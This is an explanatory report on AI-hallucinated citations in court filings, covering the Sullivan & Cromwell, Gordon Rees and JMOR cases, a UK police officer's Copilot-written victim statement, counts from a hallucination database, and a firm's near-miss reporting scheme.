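On 9 April 2026, the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion for the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. Nine days later, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) admitted in a letter to the judge that the motion contained AI hallucinations.

The firm already required lawyers to complete two training modules before using generative AI, and it tracked who had finished. It trained them to "trust nothing and verify everything", and its office manual required them to check every citation independently. The people who prepared the motion didn't follow the policy. The firm's ordinary citation review then missed both the AI's errors and others that people had apparently made by hand.

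Opposing lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner found the errors. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026) counts roughly 40 corrections to the motion and related documents, for errors including wrong page numbers and quotations that aren't in the cited cases.

This was mainly a process failure. A training record shows that a lawyer finished a course, but the firm also needed evidence that somebody had opened each case cited in this motion. The letter doesn't name the AI tool or explain who skipped the check or why. The emergency motion suggests haste, but the firm didn't give that as a reason.

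The firm's response was much better than its review. The partner in charge learned of the errors on a Thursday evening and phoned Boies Schiller the next day to apologise. On Saturday, he sent the judge a letter listing every correction and promised a corrected motion the same day. The firm also rechecked its other filings in the case and found clerical mistakes but no more AI errors. The letter doesn't mention checking the same lawyers' work for other clients, which would have been a sensible next step. In June, the court recognised the foreign insolvency proceedings, and the firm was still acting for the liquidators in July, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *S&C Represents Joint Provisional Liquidators of Prince Group in Global Recovery Efforts* (2026).

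A firm can't count on its opponents to find its mistakes. Barago describes a 2025 California appeal in which the other side apparently noticed fabricated quotations only after the court had. The adviser's clients are even less likely to spot an error, because they pay for a summary to avoid reading the lease.

### Gordon Rees before and after its new policy

Gordon Rees, another large US law firm, had required its staff to verify AI-generated material since June 2023. Two years later, one of its lawyers filed a motion with false citations in an Alabama hospital's bankruptcy case. *Memorandum Opinion and Order Regarding Sanctions Against Cassie D. Preston* (U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Middle District of Alabama, 2025) describes what happened next.

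Two opponents listed the errors on 21 August 2025. On 26 August, less than 90 minutes before the hearing, Preston filed two more documents with further errors. The new documents reused a fabricated quotation from the first motion and attributed it to a different case. When the judge asked whether anyone had used generative AI to prepare the motion, she said no. She later admitted that this was untrue and that she had known somebody else had used AI.

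Gordon Rees (2025) told the court that the firm's management learned of the matter only after the judge issued an order on 28 August. For a week, the lawyer accused of the errors was also the one deciding how to respond. The adviser can avoid this by having every outside complaint about an AI-assisted summary go to both the compliance officer and the surveyor who signed the summary.

Once the firm knew of the problem, it paid the opponents' legal fees of $55,721 in full. Its IT department listed about 2,700 documents that Preston had prepared, and a partner checked the citations in her court filings and found one other affected case, in Georgia. In September, the firm adopted a policy that lawyers must check every citation before filing. The judge found that the firm had taken reasonable steps and did not sanction it, although the firm had no record that Preston had acknowledged its AI policies.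 He publicly reprimanded Preston and revoked her permission to appear in his court.

Above the Law's *Am Law 100 Firm Accused Of Filing Brief Riddled With AI Hallucinations* reports further problems with Gordon Rees's citations. In December 2025, a federal magistrate judge in California found that some citations in one of the firm's briefs didn't support the explanations beside them, and warned its lawyers not to file hallucinated ones. The lawyers may have written that brief before the September policy. In another case, *Huynh v. Redis Labs*, an opponent alleges that a Gordon Rees brief reversed the holdings of real cases and invented quotations. The opponent also alleges that the same partner was responsible for both briefs, but does not explicitly blame AI.

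These later cases don't show that the new policy failed, because a large firm files so many documents that a few bad ones are weak evidence about the rest. The firm could test the policy by checking the citations in a random sample of briefs filed since September 2025. The measures described to the Alabama court were mostly rules and training, and included no such follow-up test.

### The wrong draft in JMOR

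In June 2026, a Florida appeal court dismissed a petition full of false citations and ordered the lawyer who filed it to explain himself. He replied that he normally has AI write a first draft, then verifies every citation and revises the text. He claimed he had done so this time too, but had filed the AI's original draft by mistake.

In *JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC* (2026), Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal neither accepted nor rejected a lawyer's account that he had filed the wrong draft. The judges held that this would not excuse his failure to verify the citations, and referred him to the Florida Bar. They also read the version he said he had meant to file and found that it left out the law that defeated his argument, even though that law had been settled since at least 1979.

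Hopkins, in *If your AI risk register says ‘human review', send it back*, treats the case as a failure to control versions and recommends tying each approval to a specific version of a document. This is good advice. The adviser could have its software send only the file that the surveyor signed, and cancel the signature if anyone edits the file afterwards. But this would not have fixed the Florida petition, because the supposedly correct version was also defective. The lawyer promised to confirm in future that he was filing the right draft, but that check would not catch missing law. He had apparently checked the cases the AI cited without looking for those it had omitted.

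Courts have reason to be wary when lawyers blame an AI error on someone filing the wrong draft. Barago describes an Arizona case in which lawyers blamed a law clerk for filing an earlier version of a brief. The judge called this a "blame game" and ordered the lawyers and their firms to pay the other side's fees for identifying the fabrications in the brief and seeking sanctions.

### A police officer's prompt

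An error can also get through when the AI does what the user wants. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) summarises the Guardian's account of an English assault case. The investigating officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked it for a victim personal statement that would secure the highest sentence and make a judge weep.

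The Court of Appeal rejected the offender's attempt to challenge a four-year sentence, but said that no police officer should ever prepare any witness statement in this way. The officer no longer works on the front line. Checking Copilot's text against the transcript might have caught invented facts, but the statement would still have attributed to a victim an emotion the officer chose, because the error of judgement came before the tool wrote anything. Moving one officer doesn't show whether colleagues have done the same, so the force also needs to check its other statements.

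The table separates what courts found or people admitted from what remains in dispute.

| Case | Found or admitted | Alleged or unexplained | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sullivan & Cromwell | Lawyers broke the AI policy and citation review missed the errors | Which tool they used, and why nobody checked | Process |
| Gordon Rees, Alabama | Preston filed false citations and lied about AI use | Who used the AI | Judgement, with slow escalation |
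| Gordon Rees, *Huynh* | Nothing yet | Reversed holdings and invented quotations | Too early to classify |
| JMOR | The lawyer filed false citations and missed settled law | That he filed the wrong draft | Judgement; also version control if his account is true |
| Police statement | The officer used AI to write a victim's statement | How common the practice is | Judgement |

The tool also failed in the first two cases and in JMOR, by inventing citations. But language models are well known to do this, and each firm or lawyer already had a procedure meant to catch it.

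### What courts have ordered firms to change

Courts mostly punish the lawyer who signed the document, but some have also required changes in how firms work:

- The Alabama judge ordered Gordon Rees to give its lawyers his opinion and its updated policies, and to verify that they had received them, as ABA Journal reports.
- A Kansas judge told one lawyer to file a certificate setting out internal procedures, according to Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026).
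- In Maine, a judge ordered a lawyer to create "clear procedures" at her firm to prevent a repeat (Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026) has the details).
- A Pennsylvania judge made a lawyer share his firm's new AI policy with a local lawyers' group as a lesson to others, Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) reports.
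- A court in Tulsa, Oklahoma, ordered an audit of a firm's knowledge base, the store of material that its lawyers reuse.

The Tulsa order is the most practical of these, because a false citation saved in a template can reappear in later documents after the firm has corrected the first one. The other orders result in policies, certificates and proof of receipt. Sullivan & Cromwell already had a policy and tracked its training, so a firm could obey most of these orders and still repeat its mistake. *Hill v. Workday* (2026), an order from a federal court in California, comes closer to describing the work. At a minimum, a supervising lawyer should read and understand every pleading and check its citations.

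### Counting court cases

The Tulsa case appears in a public database of AI hallucinations maintained by the French lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin. The database listed 1,522 cases at the end of May 2026. By 23 November, the total had reached 2,334, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

Nobody can calculate an error rate from the number of cases in the database, because that would require knowing how many filings contain hallucinations and how many were prepared with AI. The database includes only some of the filings with hallucinations and has no figure for how many were prepared with AI. It generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. The true total would be about 4,700 filings if courts notice half of them, or about 233,000 if they notice one in a hundred. Coverage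 is also better in the United States, where court documents are easier to obtain.

Other counts differ because their criteria differ. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, reached 100 UK cases in October by including suspected ones. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026, counting undisclosed AI use as well as hallucinations.

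The database can't show which lawyers are most careless either. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, analysed 114 American cases involving lawyers and found that 90% of the firms were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. But she didn't compare this with how many filings such firms make or how often they use AI. Large firms may also catch more errors before filing. Another 160 American cases involved people without lawyers.

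The number of cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools. He may be right, but recent figures are likely to rise as he finds more decisions. The total grew by 812 after the end of May, and only 493 of those cases date from the third and fourth quarters. Even if a third of the second quarter's cases date from June, about 170 of the additions were decisions made before June.

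### Near misses and why people hide them

A near miss is an error that someone catches before it does harm. The adviser's surveyors correct about 130 faulty drafts a year, and the log already records those, so the firm asks for a separate report only when an error has got past at least one check. For example, a surveyor signs a summary, then remembers a later deed that it omits and stops the email before it goes out. Because the faulty summary never reaches a client, the firm would not learn that its check for missing deeds had failed without her report.

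The practitioner fills in a form, which takes about two minutes, describing what happened, how she noticed the error and what it might have led to. The tool owner replies within a week to explain what the firm will change, because people soon stop filling in forms that nobody seems to read.

People have several reasons to keep quiet about an AI error. Preston told the Alabama court that she had become defensive and was "not fully truthful out of fear". A surveyor may worry that colleagues will think less of her for using AI, and some evidence suggests they would. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people trusted someone less after learning that they had used AI. Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use, so hiding it is risky. Staff who use a banned tool have even more to lose by reporting its mistakes, which is a good reason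 to offer them an approved one.

The best-known evidence for reporting without punishment comes from aviation. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots and others. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, unless the violation involved an accident or a crime. Denmark introduced confidential, non-punitive reporting for air traffic controllers in 2001, and reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Most of that increase must have been events that previously went unreported, because the controllers hadn't become more careless.

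Amy Edmondson found something similar in a 1996 study of hospital nursing units. Units with better leadership and working relationships had higher recorded rates of medication errors, apparently because nurses there were more willing to discuss them. Neither her study, which covered only a few units, nor the Danish figures can show that reporting reduced harm. There is even less evidence about AI errors in professional firms. But filling in a reporting form takes the adviser very little effort, and fear of punishment is a plausible reason for silence in any workplace.

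The firm promises not to discipline anyone for an honest mistake reported within two working days. The promise doesn't cover lying, deliberately skipping a review or hiding an error from a client. Anyone who reports an error must still make sure the client is told. In a team of ten, colleagues can usually guess who made an anonymous report, so the promise matters more than anonymity. The outside partner also compares the reports with the quarterly sample. If the sample reveals errors that surveyors knew about but didn't report, she asks what put them off before she asks for more reports.
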